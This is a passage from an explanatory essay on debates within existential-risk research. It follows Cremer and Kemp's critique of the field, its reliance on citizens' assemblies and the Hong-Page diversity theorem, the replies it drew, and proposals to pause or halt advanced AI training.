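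Cremer and Kemp worry especially about Bostrom's proposals for constant surveillance, which an aspiring autocrat could quote. Bostrom attached caveats, but they point out that he published the proposals under the heading "Policy Implications" in a journal for policymakers. They think governments should first consider stopping a dangerous technology, and they cite the 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification as proof that this can work. The treaty is not a demanding test, because weather modification had never been a very effective weapon and peaceful uses are still allowed.

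Cremer and Kemp's main safeguard is democracy, with assemblies of ordinary citizens debating and approving the field's recommendations. Their case rests partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that diverse groups can solve problems better than groups of the ablest individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem has very little bearing on real groups. It assumes that whenever one member gets stuck, another can improve on the answer, which is much of what it sets out to prove. The proposal also conflicts with evidence that voters seldom reward preparation for disasters. Cremer and Kemp answer that people often become more concerned after studying a danger together, as happened in citizens' assemblies on climate change. But a legislature still has to adopt an assembly's recommendations, and its members answer to voters who mostly haven't studied the danger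 in this way.

### Replies and reforms

The most common reply to the charge of narrow values is that people can worry about extinction without accepting longtermism. The writer Scott Alexander argued this in 2022, on the grounds that the feared disasters could kill people alive now. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test applies the same idea by counting only living Americans. Cremer and Kemp agree that many moral views oppose extinction, but they deny that those views support the wider aim of securing a vast, technologically advanced future.

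Part of the field has moved closer to its critics' views. Beard and Hobson printed the critique as the second chapter of their anthology and wrote that the field's focus on technologies such as AI was arguably disproportionate. Another chapter describes ParEvo, a method in which groups of participants write branching stories about the future and then evaluate them. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a newer think tank, works on Latin American perspectives. The proposal that citizens should approve recommendations before officials act on them has made much less progress.

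The complaint that researchers treat technology as unstoppable is now out of date for AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking developers to pause, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the agreement to halt more powerful training runs, both belong to the tradition that Cremer and Kemp criticised. However, the draft agreement provides for sabotage and military force, which are the kind of exceptional measures Cremer and Kemp feared.
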